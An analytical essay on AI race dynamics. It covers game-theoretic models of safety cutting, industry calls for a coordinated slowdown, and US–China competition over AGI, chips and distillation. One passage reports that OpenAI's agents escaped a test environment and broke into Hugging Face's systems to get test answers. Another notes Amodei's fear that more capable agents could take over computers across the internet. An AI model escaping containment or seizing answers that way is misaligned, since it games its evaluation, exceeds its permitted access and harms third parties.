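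Suppose the leading team has a capability of 0.8, the second team has 0.5, both know this, and *e* is 1. If the second team drops all its precautions, it scores 0.5. The leader can choose a safety level as high as 0.3, the size of its lead, because 0.8 − 0.3 is also 0.5, but with any more safety it would fall behind. It therefore settles at 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent.

If enmity (*e*) falls to 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.6, which gives it a score of 0.2. The second team could still win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3, but it would value that win at just under 0.3 and the leader's safer win at 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3. It has nothing to gain by overtaking, so the chance of disaster falls to 40 per cent.

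A lone team wins whatever it does, so its expected value equals its safety level, *s*. Cutting safety from 1 to 0.9 would lower that value by 0.1 and bring no benefit, so the team keeps every precaution. In this model, all the danger comes from a team believing it has a rival to beat, whether or not the rival exists. If a lone team with a capability of 0.8 wrongly believed that a hostile rival had a capability of 0.5, it would cut its safety to 0.3 and accept a 70 per cent chance of disaster.

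Armstrong and colleagues also considered teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *se* more to it than letting an equally careful rival win, so the gain is *εse*/*µ*. The cost is *ε*/*n*, because the team would have won one time in *n* anyway and now runs a greater risk when it does. The gain and the cost balance at

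*s* = *µ*/(*en*),

or at full safety if that figure is above 1. With two teams and *µ* and *e* both at 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent.

The formulas give these chances of disaster when *µ* is 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everyone knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
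| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

In this model, disaster is more likely when there are more teams and more enmity between them. Extra teams can sometimes reduce the danger if each knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, because then only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team seldom beats many others. Surprisingly, knowing more about capabilities makes the contest more dangerous, because a leader that learns its rival is just behind has very little room for precautions.

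Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, found that this result depends on the older model's extreme assumption that even the tiniest lead guarantees victory. Real research involves luck. They built a model with two competitors in which they could vary how much a small lead matters, which they call decisiveness.

In their model, learning a rival's position can lower or raise the danger. Two competitors that discover they are far apart have less reason to fight and can take more safety precautions, while two that discover they are close may start taking fewer. When a small lead is likely to decide the winner, the second effect is larger, and it is safer for each competitor to know only its own position. When luck matters more, it is often safer for both to know each other's positions as well.

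Emery and colleagues also dropped the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. The danger then grows with the harm a losing team can do, partly because teams that are behind take more risks. If everyone's safety depends on everyone's efforts, each team is also tempted to leave safety work to the others, as countries are with cutting carbon emissions.

The effect of knowing a rival's position depends on whether an AI company can gain a permanent lead. News that a competitor was a few weeks behind would be dangerous if an intelligence explosion would make that lead permanent, but it should matter much less if companies keep overtaking each other every few months.

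The percentages come from the model's assumptions, not from data about real companies, so the 70 per cent is not a forecast. Armstrong and colleagues also assume that safety always slows development, which is too simple. OpenAI has argued that safety and speed often go together, because its best safety work has come from working with its most capable models. A company can also lose customers by releasing something careless. But the model does explain why sincerely wanting safety may not be enough. Every team in it wants to avoid disaster, and the leader still cuts its precautions to stay ahead. Anthropic's promise to delay only while it has a significant lead follows the same logic, since the lead gives it time to delay without falling behind.

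### Asking to slow down together

In July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, warned that automated AI research could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. It described each company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing the whole field.

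The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan. They did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted the option to slow down later, with support from a third party. A government could also check that every company was following the same rules, which the companies would struggle to do themselves.

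OpenAI disclosed that, just before the letter, its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to a test. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its training. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that he had discussed with White House officials the need to slow down, and that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording.

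On 12 September, Amodei went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that work on safety could keep up. He did not want them to stop training models. He called for a slower pace because AI was increasingly speeding up its own development, and because he feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents that behaved as OpenAI's had could take over computers across the internet.

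Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same sort of access as its employees, so they could check whether it was keeping its promises. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China, although Amodei also fears that China could take the lead. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. The second step needed the cooperation of its competitors, and probably of the government, because competitors that agree to slow development may be breaking antitrust law.

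Altman, Hassabis and Musk, whose company SpaceXAI makes the chatbot Grok, expressed support the same day. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories put aside years of feuds within nine hours. Amodei had suggested that the government "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not think it had to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting.

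Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), the plaintiffs allege that the companies made an illegal deal, largely through the executives' exchange, and that it would make paid subscriptions less valuable. They do not object to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. But in September both looked difficult to get, because President Trump had rejected the calls for regulation and Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption.

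The subscribers assume that the companies would otherwise be racing. They allege an agreement that progress "should be slower than competition would otherwise produce". The court has to decide whether there was any agreement, since four executives can publicly support the same idea without promising each other anything.

### Is a request to slow down evidence of a race?

Asking competitors to slow down too makes most sense for companies that would like to go slower but fear being overtaken. A company that was not racing could slow down by itself, and would have little reason to care whether its competitors did the same. Rivals can want limits and still be in an arms race. During the naval race between Germany and Britain, Tirpitz eventually accepted a fixed ratio of German to British ships.

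But companies may have other reasons to ask for a joint slowdown. Firms that sell similar products often benefit from competing less, which is why antitrust laws exist. "Competitive pressure" is also a convenient excuse for a company that wants to go fast anyway. The request is therefore weak evidence by itself, but it is more convincing alongside Scott's email and Google's code red, which came years before anyone needed to justify a slowdown.

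In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) suspects that Anthropic has a commercial motive. He points out that the company was beating OpenAI, had been profitable for two consecutive quarters and was preparing to sell shares to the public. He thinks Amodei's concern is probably genuine but secondary to his ambitions, because he was "not worried enough to delay going public". In Karpf's view, every part of the plan would help Anthropic, which wants the government to require everyone to carry out the tests and audits that it already does.

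Karpf is also sceptical about the outside evaluators. The law requires banks to accept government supervisors, whose authority comes from the threat of large fines. Evaluators who work at Anthropic by invitation would either depend on the company's backers for high salaries or earn far less than the employees they sit beside, and would eventually apply for jobs at the company. Karpf compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at Enron.

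This is a good argument for giving the job to a government, but a less persuasive explanation of why the companies want to slow down. If they all slow down equally, the leader keeps its lead, which makes it odd that Altman and Musk supported the idea. They might have hoped to catch up, since a limit on the most capable models would hold back the leader first. A slowdown could suit a leader or a follower, depending on the rules, so knowing whether a company is ahead or behind is not enough to tell whether it is sincere.

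Companies can act out of self-interest and still be in a race. Karpf himself describes a few companies "in an outright race to win market share and attract investor cash". If he is right that Anthropic wants rules that would protect its lead, the company is still trying to win.

### Innovation race or arms race

The leading AI companies know about each other, compete for the same researchers and customers, and have repeatedly changed their plans because of what a rival did. Their goals are not identical, but they are close enough for one company's success to threaten another's. The race is therefore real and not just perceived, which supports Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's claim that American companies are racing each other.

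Competition between AI companies is mostly not an arms race. The term can apply to private groups, since Gray used it for Irish militias, but those militias were arming to fight each other, whereas OpenAI and Google want to take each other's customers. Armed forces do use some of the companies' models, and the Hugging Face incident showed that a model can break into another company's computers, but none of the companies is building up force to use against the others.

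Armstrong and colleagues call their model an "AI arms race", although none of the teams in it has a weapon. In the model, hurrying makes everyone less safe, and "innovation race" does not convey that danger. It suggests competition between carmakers, whose haste mostly endangers their own customers. "Arms race" would fit better if Musk's fear of an "AGI dictatorship" proved justified, because the first company to build AGI would then have power over its competitors and everyone else, even if it had only set out to sell a product.

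## Is China racing the United States?

Evidence that American AI companies are racing each other does not show that the United States is racing China. That would need a second active participant in China. It could be the government, which has plans for the whole economy, or the AI companies, which compete with each other as well as with American firms. They may want different things, so the table lists them separately.

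| Condition | Chinese government | Leading Chinese AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Knows about the rivalry | Yes | Yes |
| Wants AGI | Mentions it only briefly in published plans | Several say they do |
| Adjusts its effort to the United States | Clearly on chips, much less clearly on AGI | Apparently, but with less money and fewer advanced chips |

### AGI in the government's plans

In August 2025 the State Council (2025), China's cabinet, issued the AI+ Initiative, a programme for getting people and businesses to use AI. Its targets are for new smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70 per cent of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. Proposed uses include crop breeding, farm drones, virtual teachers, childcare and bidding for public contracts. Transformer points out that the initiative does not mention AGI or superintelligence.

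Parts of the initiative would help an AGI project anyway. The State Council supports work on AI chips, new model designs and "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters. But it also wants Chinese developers to publish their models and tools for anyone to use. A government that expected the first AGI to bring lasting dominance would have reason to keep its best work secret, but Rendall and colleagues do not yet see the level of secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race. Openness is weaker evidence against a race than it seems, though, because a follower gives away little by publishing models that are behind the leader's, and it can stop publishing once it catches up.

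China's 15th Five-Year Plan, which the legislature approved in March 2026 and which runs until 2030, does mention AGI. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to do so. In EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, the government promises to encourage several technologies, including AI agents and robots, "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI".

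People disagree about how much the mention of AGI in China's five-year plan means. In the LessWrong forum discussion *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan*, one participant noted that AGI gets less than half a sentence in a 140-page document. Another thought the phrase was ambiguous and warned against relying on a machine translation. According to Transformer, the Chinese term is closer to "general-purpose artificial intelligence", so it could mean either AI with many uses or AI that matches people.

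Other passages in the plan are just as tentative. Under brain research, the government promises to build a "brain-inspired general intelligence system", but gives no details or deadline. It also commits to studying the feasibility of ultra-large computing clusters, the sort that an AGI programme might need, but not to building one. It promises feasibility studies for a research station on the Moon and water projects at Dongting Lake too. For nuclear power, by contrast, it sets a target of about 110 gigawatts.

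MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) makes the plan sound more like a sprint, with "extraordinary measures" to help China lead in AI and other fields. In EUCLERA's translation, the equivalent phrase, "unconventional measures", applies to a list that includes computer chips, machine tools and basic software, where China depends on other countries. The plan discusses AI in the next section, in more ordinary language about research and practical uses. Better chips would still help Chinese companies build better AI.

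The government still wants to come out ahead of its rival. The plan describes rivalry between major countries as more intense than ever and calls on China to "seize strategic advantages in AI industrial applications". It is less clear, though, what the government wants to win. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* concludes that its priority is to spread practical uses of AI through the economy. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Transformer that the Communist Party has long judged AI by what it can do for the Party's goals within about five years.

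The comparison with electricity can understate how seriously the Chinese government takes AI. Arcesati writes in *China's next five-year bet on AI* that Beijing sees AI as "unlike any other general-purpose technology", and that its "all-in embrace" of AI may not succeed. But a government can bet heavily on AI without believing that the first country to reach AGI will dominate the rest.

### The limits of public plans

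Half a sentence about AGI in China's public plans does not rule out a secret project to reach AGI first, because a government can leave its most important projects out of such plans. The Soviet Union hid a Moon rocket and a huge biological weapons programme for years, and a Chinese AGI project would be an obvious thing to hide.

But ministries and provinces use the Five-Year Plan to decide what to support, so a plan that hid the government's real priority from foreigners would also misdirect much of the country's own effort. A secret project would also need an enormous number of chips. Transformer considers central control of the country's computing power necessary for a serious state-led attempt at AGI, and earlier in 2026 it found no concerted move by the government to establish such control. This is better evidence than the wording of the plan, because it concerns what the government has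 done. It could soon be out of date, though, since the government has considerable power over the companies that own the chips and could change course.

According to Janes, a publisher of defence intelligence, the plan gives priority to the Chinese armed forces' shift to "intelligentised" warfare, including AI and autonomous systems. This supports the idea of a literal arms race better than anything the Chinese government has published about AGI. But as with the Pentagon's request for drones, one would still have to show that the other side's forces were the reason for the shift.

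### Companies that want AGI

The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all spoken of pursuing AGI, according to Transformer, although Chinese researchers disagree about what it is and how to reach it. Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts the dominant Silicon Valley view that developers can get there by putting ever more computing power into language models. He and Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of computing's Turing Award, argue that true AGI must have a body and be able to act in the physical world. Graham Webster of Stanford finds that most Chinese discussion contains little of the American "heroic narrative", in which one laboratory crosses a threshold and begins a new era for humanity.

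Some Chinese attitudes to AGI are changing. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) recalls that several experts had long insisted that China was not "AGI-pilled", slang for being convinced that AGI is coming and will matter enormously. In June, after Anthropic described its Mythos model as edging closer to self-improvement, *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese developers were trying to close the gap. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026) writes in *Trump on superintelligence* that by November Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training" and Tencent's chief AI scientist had called self-improvement "a very plain idea".

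These remarks matter because self-improvement is the best candidate for a finish line in AI. A company trying to build a model that trains itself has the same goal as Anthropic, whatever it calls that goal. But remarks are weak evidence, and a publicly traded company such as Zhipu has investors to impress. Rapley (2026), in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, did not think a breakthrough in self-improvement looked imminent in China.

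The blogger's impression is that Chinese AI companies have become "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning that they expect AGI but have not taken up the idea of artificial superintelligence (ASI). If so, they are pursuing an extremely valuable product rather than a decisive strategic advantage. They could then be in the same innovation race as OpenAI and Google without sharing the American fear that the winner will rule the world.

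### Money and computing power

Most Chinese developers are not close competitors of American ones in spending. Zhipu has raised about $2 billion from investors and its sale of shares, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. According to Kyle Chan of Brookings, American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on new data centres to create AGI. The figures for Zhipu and OpenAI probably overstate the gap between the two countries, because they leave out companies such as Alibaba, which can fund AI from its other businesses. Caixin Global's *Tech Self-Reliance, AI Take Spotlight in China’s Five-Year Plan* (2025) puts China's AI industry at more than 900 billion yuan, or about $125 billion, in 2024. But that figure covers more than 5,300 companies and measures the industry's size, not its spending on frontier models.

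The Chinese state could afford to do more. The Five-Year Plan puts the country's spending on research and development at 2.8 per cent of an economy of 140 trillion yuan, which is nearly 4 trillion yuan (more than $500 billion) a year across all fields. One per cent of that would be more than twice what Zhipu has raised in total. If the government thought that AGI would decide the country's future, one might expect it to have moved a noticeable part of this money to AGI by now.

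Chinese laboratories cannot easily buy the most advanced chips, however, because the American government restricts their sale. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that the laboratories have too few of these chips and too little capital to justify betting everything on scale. Ng thinks spreading AI through the economy suits China better because the country has strong industry, plenty of sector-specific data and many capable engineers.

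Ng's explanation is plausible, but it weakens the case that China is not racing. If Chinese laboratories spend less because they cannot get the chips, their spending does not show how badly they want to win. In Richardson's equations, a side can build slowly because it reacts weakly to its rival or because it faces strong constraints. A chip shortage is such a constraint. Chinese laboratories may be trying as hard as American ones, and would spend more if they could get the chips.

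It is hard to tell from Chinese developers' work on efficiency whether they are racing toward AGI. Chan counts efficiency among the kinds of progress they are pursuing instead of scale, and Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes this choice both to constraints on the industry and to government policy. A company that learns to train a good model on fewer chips may be trying to make cheap products for Chinese factories, or it may be pursuing AGI in the only way open to it.

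### Reactions to American moves

American export controls offer a rough test of whether China reacts to the United States. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment to make them. It widened the rules over the next two years, and in April 2025 the Trump administration banned sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with the earlier limits. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* reports that by that May China had restricted rare earths and other critical minerals in retaliation, and Huawei was trying to rebuild the whole chip supply chain inside China. According to Caixin Global, the controls spurred Huawei and another Chinese company, Cambricon, to expand their work on chips. The Five-Year Plan then listed chips first among the technologies that deserve unconventional measures.

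Both the government and the companies have therefore changed what they do because of the United States, at considerable cost, but this is weak evidence of a race to AGI. A country that lost access to foreign chips would want its own even if it needed them only for phones, cars and hospital software. The American controls were also meant to hold China back, so China was reacting to that obstruction and not necessarily to American progress in AI.

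Evidence that Chinese companies respond to American models is more direct but scarcer. Chow's report on self-improvement is one example. Distillation, in which a follower trains its models on the outputs of the leader's models, also lets the follower speed up when the leader does. Americans react to Chinese models too. In January 2025, DeepSeek released its R1 model on the day Trump took office and revoked Biden's executive order on AI. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, said R1 showed that the race was very competitive and that Trump had been right to revoke the order. Chinese companies have since released stronger models, such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.

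It is harder to know what China would do if the United States slowed down. Rapley believes the Chinese authorities think Americans are welcome to slow their own AI development if it frightens them, but do not intend to slow China's. By the definition used here, this is closer to evidence that China is not racing, though people often treat it as proof that it is. A government that would continue at the same pace whatever its rival did is not adjusting its effort to the rival, but it could still overtake a rival that stopped.

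### Chinese officials and the word "race"

In September 2026 China's commerce ministry criticized an essay in which Dario Amodei called for a slower pace of AI development. Amodei had also asked the American government not to sell China powerful chips or the machines that make them, and to crack down on smuggling. The ministry took the essay as more evidence that the United States wants "technological hegemony" in AI, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). Stan observes that the ministry was treating a chief executive's personal blog post as if it were White House policy.

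The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, quoted researchers who developed the point. Xiang Ligang, who comments on technology policy, said that Amodei was openly trying to widen the American lead while accepting that a slowdown would eventually need China's cooperation. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. These objections are fair regardless of who published them.

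The foreign ministry rejected the language of racing more broadly. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only hamper the global governance of AI. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), also in the Global Times, quotes Xin Qiang of Fudan University, who warned against a winner-takes-all approach and against rules that would lock in existing advantages. It also quotes Ma Jihua, a technology analyst, who said that China's progress in AI "will not be constrained by the US".

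*Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), an opinion piece by Edemilson Paraná in the state magazine Beijing Review, is more candid about the rivalry. Paraná thinks strategic competition between the two countries will not soften, because AI has become too important. He objects to the word "race" because innovation crosses borders, and because a government that assumes any restraint will let the other side move ahead has every reason to accelerate. He says American restrictions encourage China to become self-reliant, and Chinese advances then make the American government want more restrictions. If he is right, the two countries are already in a security dilemma, with each reacting to the other.

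China has an interest in rejecting the word "race". It is behind in frontier models and short of chips, so it gains if Americans come to see their export controls as the product of a bad metaphor. It also gains if other countries see it as the cooperative power. Chinese officials would probably reject the word even if China were racing, just as Soviet officials denied that they had been racing to the Moon, so their rejection is little evidence either way.

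In mid-November, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory, published an article warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan considers this the strongest language about such a risk to appear in a Chinese outlet this authoritative. The article does not call for slowing down, and it may not reflect a change of policy.

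The Cairo Review article speculated in 2025 that Chinese officials knew of the American idea of a decisive strategic advantage but had probably not thought through what it implied. The *Qiushi* article suggests that at least some people close to the leadership are now thinking about AI that could provide one. This could make the government more cautious, but it could also persuade the government that it must not let Americans build such AI first.

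### The Trump–Xi talks

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Washington between 23 and 25 September 2026. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that they agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI safety. American officials had spoken of a formal dialogue and a possible way for the two governments to contact each other after serious incidents. According to Beijing Review, the leaders also agreed to work together to prevent the misuse of AI, and to draw on each other's strengths instead of guarding against each other.

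The White House added that the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". An official who uses the new term after September 2026 may mean either a chatbot or AI far beyond human ability, so official use of it is a poor guide to anyone's goals.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Publicly, Trump rejected global regulation of AI and Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day Trump said that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

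Little of this seems to be in writing. China's official record of the November meeting is short and, according to jacquesthibs, adds few details. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that the agreement on military decisions comes from Bessent's account of the talks and that neither government has explained how it would work. The dispute over chips also remained open, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Michelle Ng, 2026).

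Rival countries can negotiate in the middle of a race, as Britain and Germany did during their naval race, so the talks are not evidence that there is no race. A channel for reporting accidents is most useful to governments that distrust each other. Trump and Xi are not known to have agreed to anything that limits how fast either country develops AI. The talks do show that each government takes the other seriously as its counterpart in AI, which is one of the conditions for a race.

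### Chip sales and the American side of the race

The American government has talked about racing far more than China's has, but its chip policy has not always matched its words. Under Biden, the two were fairly consistent. Senior officials came to believe that AGI might arrive soon and give its first owner lasting dominance, and they restricted chip exports to slow China down.

The Trump administration has alternately tightened and loosened its limits on advanced AI chips. Eight months after banning the H20, it was prepared to let Nvidia sell China the much more powerful H200 under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues treat that decision as evidence against the idea that the administration was consistently racing. In November 2026, it tightened the limits again just before the Shenzhen meeting, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at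 Third Summit* (2026).

If the race is to AGI, selling the H200 to China is hard to explain, because it would ease the Chinese laboratories' worst shortage, which is chips. But several of Trump's advisers did not believe in that race. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". For Sacks, winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack", so he preferred Chinese AI on American chips to a policy that would encourage China to make its own chips. On that view, every H200 sold to China is a sale Huawei loses, and the decision fits a race for customers quite well.

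A simpler explanation is that the government adopted the policy because an important company asked for it, and then described it as part of a race. Nvidia wanted the sales, called the controls "misguided" and argued that America "wins" by sharing its technology with the world. Under either explanation, the H200 decision is evidence against the idea that the American government as a whole was racing China to AGI in late 2025, though it is not evidence that American companies had slowed down.

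### One race or two

Perhaps both countries are racing, but toward different goals. Rapley compares the United States to a sprinter and China to a marathon runner. The Americans want to be the first to reach superintelligence, and the Chinese want to use AI throughout their economy. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) draws a similar contrast, describing Chinese officials as focused on widespread use of AI that they can monitor and steer.

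This fits the evidence about the Chinese government better than a single race to AGI does. The State Council set targets for AI use, not for the abilities of the best model, and its plan's boldest language about winning in AI concerns industrial uses. Ó hÉigeartaigh claims that the race for dominance through superintelligence is largely a fiction. Judging by the public record, that is right about the Chinese government. It is less certain for Chinese companies, since several want AGI and at least two now talk about self-improving AI.

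The division into two events also oversimplifies the American side. Sacks and Krishnan were talking about adoption, and much of the 2025 AI Action Plan concerns it too. Both governments share the goal of getting other countries to build on their technology. The American plan promotes exports of American hardware and software, while the Five-Year Plan calls for globally open-source systems, an AI cooperation centre and help for poorer countries. According to Rapley, China also offers its rules on AI as a model to trading partners that adopt its systems. A ministry that chooses one country's system may be less likely to buy the other's, so the two governments are competing for markets and influence, which makes this an innovation race.

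Developing AGI and putting AI to everyday use both require chips, electricity and skilled engineers, and a data centre that runs AI models for hospitals and factories can also train a frontier model. If the Chinese government spent five years building computing power for everyday uses and then decided to pursue AGI, it would find it easier to start. American officials watching the data centres go up could not be sure whether it had already made that decision.

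## The argument that slowing down lets the rival win

Many Americans think the safest response to this uncertainty is to stay ahead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took that view in June 2026, as Seth (2026) reported in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*. In September, the heads of several American laboratories called for a slower pace. President Trump refused because he sees AI as a contest with China for leadership, according to Garekar (2026) in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. Leavy (2026) sided with Trump in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

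Politicians tend to state the argument in a sentence. Leopold Aschenbrenner, Anthropic and Dario Amodei have made it at greater length, and all three also believe that AI could escape human control.

### The case for staying ahead

Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to decide which countries dominate the rest. He wrote, in a passage quoted in *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), that "the free world's very survival will be at stake" in the race to AGI, and that China could still compete. He also wanted a lead for safety, because a country two years ahead can stop to fix a dangerous model, but one two months ahead may not dare to.

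Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes two possible futures. In one, the United States has tightened its chip controls and stopped Chinese companies from copying American models, which are 12 to 24 months ahead. This gives democracies "critical breathing room" to set the rules for AI. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China makes up the difference by putting them to use faster. Anthropic fears this because repression has always needed many people to carry it out, and powerful AI might do the work instead. Anthropic also thinks "race" is a misleading word, since there is no finish line, so the argument for staying ahead can be made without the metaphor.

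In his September essay, Amodei called for a slower pace, but he thinks democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, according to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026). If they slow down by more, those projects could pull ahead and be able to "militarily dominate democracies". In December he said he would support an outright pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China (Betz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*).

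Put together, these versions rest on five premises:

1. The rival is close enough to overtake.
2. It would keep going if the leader slowed down.
3. It would not accept an agreement to slow down, or would not keep one.
4. A lead would last long enough to matter.
5. The rival's victory would be worse than the added risk of haste.

All five could be true even if the rival were not racing.

### How close China is

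Anthropic estimates that American models are at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones, though it says such estimates are uncertain. The gap in chips is much wider. An analysis Anthropic cites projects that Huawei will produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Another study estimates that tighter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI industry.

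These figures seem to weaken the claim that the United States cannot slow down without letting China win, since a country with that many more chips ought to have some time to spare. Anthropic replies that Chinese laboratories have more computing power than Huawei's output suggests. American prosecutors have charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models on American chips in South-East Asian data centres, which is legal because the export rules restrict selling chips but not using them remotely.

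If Anthropic is right, the United States could protect its lead by closing these loopholes, without building anything faster. In Senate testimony, Chhabra (2025) called access to chips and chip-making tools the most significant factor within American control that could let China catch up. Someone could accept this argument for export controls and still want American companies to slow down. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say a racing country has two priorities, holding back its competitor and avoiding anything that slows its own work, but a country can pursue the first without the second.

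How close the two countries are also depends on what one measures. Bauschard points out that the United States could have the best model for mathematics while China has AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. Anthropic partly agrees, since it thinks faster adoption could make up for weaker models. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies how technologies spread, doubts that China would adopt AI faster. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he notes that Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, even though China has strong cloud companies.

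### Whether China would keep going

Chinese AI companies have their own researchers, customers and investors, and their government wants AI used throughout the economy for its own reasons. If American laboratories stopped work tomorrow, the Chinese ones would very probably continue. But they would overtake the American laboratories only if they progressed fast enough, and how fast a developer that is behind progresses can depend on how fast the leader does.

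One reason is distillation, in which the follower sends the leading model a huge number of questions and tasks, collects the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. This gives the follower training data that it would otherwise have to create itself, at great expense.

Anthropic forbids the use of its models in China and accuses Chinese laboratories of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to get around its access controls and distil the models. OpenAI and Google have also condemned the practice. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*, Anthropic says Chinese laboratories stay near the frontier through distillation and the use of smuggled and foreign-based chips. Anthropic also says that a Chinese state-owned publication called distillation the "back door" on which the country's laboratories depend, and that a former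 ByteDance researcher said it saved them from building their own supply of training data.

Followers can also learn from a leader by reading its papers, hiring its staff, or using its models to write code and plan experiments. A government could steal a model's weights, the numbers set in training that are enough to run it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale whose highest level would stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. They put AI companies at level two or three.

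Followers can be quick. OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1, which did much the same, four months later. We can't tell from this interval how much DeepSeek learned from OpenAI. It might have copied, or it might already have been working on the same idea, as Huntington would have expected of two laboratories with the same problem. OpenAI did not show users o1's full reasoning, so DeepSeek could not simply have trained on it. But DeepSeek could still have learned that the approach worked, which would have saved it from spending money on approaches that didn't. R1's low price was also less of a shock than many people thought. Amodei told Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk that costs had already been falling for some time.

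How much the leader would lose by slowing down depends heavily on this. Suppose the United States is nine months ahead, both countries have been improving at the same speed, and American laboratories then work at half speed for a year, making six months of progress.

| Share of China's speed that comes from following the United States | China's progress in that year | American lead at the end |
|---|---|---|
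| None | 12 months' worth | 3 months |
| Half | 9 months' worth | 6 months |
| All | 6 months' worth | 9 months |

At half speed, the United States would lose its lead in a year and a half if China's progress were entirely independent. If half of China's progress came from following the United States, the lead would last three years. If all of it did, China would slow down along with the United States, which could stay ahead indefinitely.

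The table makes following look more fragile than it is, because a follower can go on learning from everything the leader has already released. A slowdown in new American models might therefore take months to affect Chinese ones. The follower would close most of the gap, then slow down as it ran out of things to copy, so distillation is much better for catching up than for overtaking. A country has good reason to worry about distillation if it wants to stay two years ahead, but less if it only wants to avoid falling behind.

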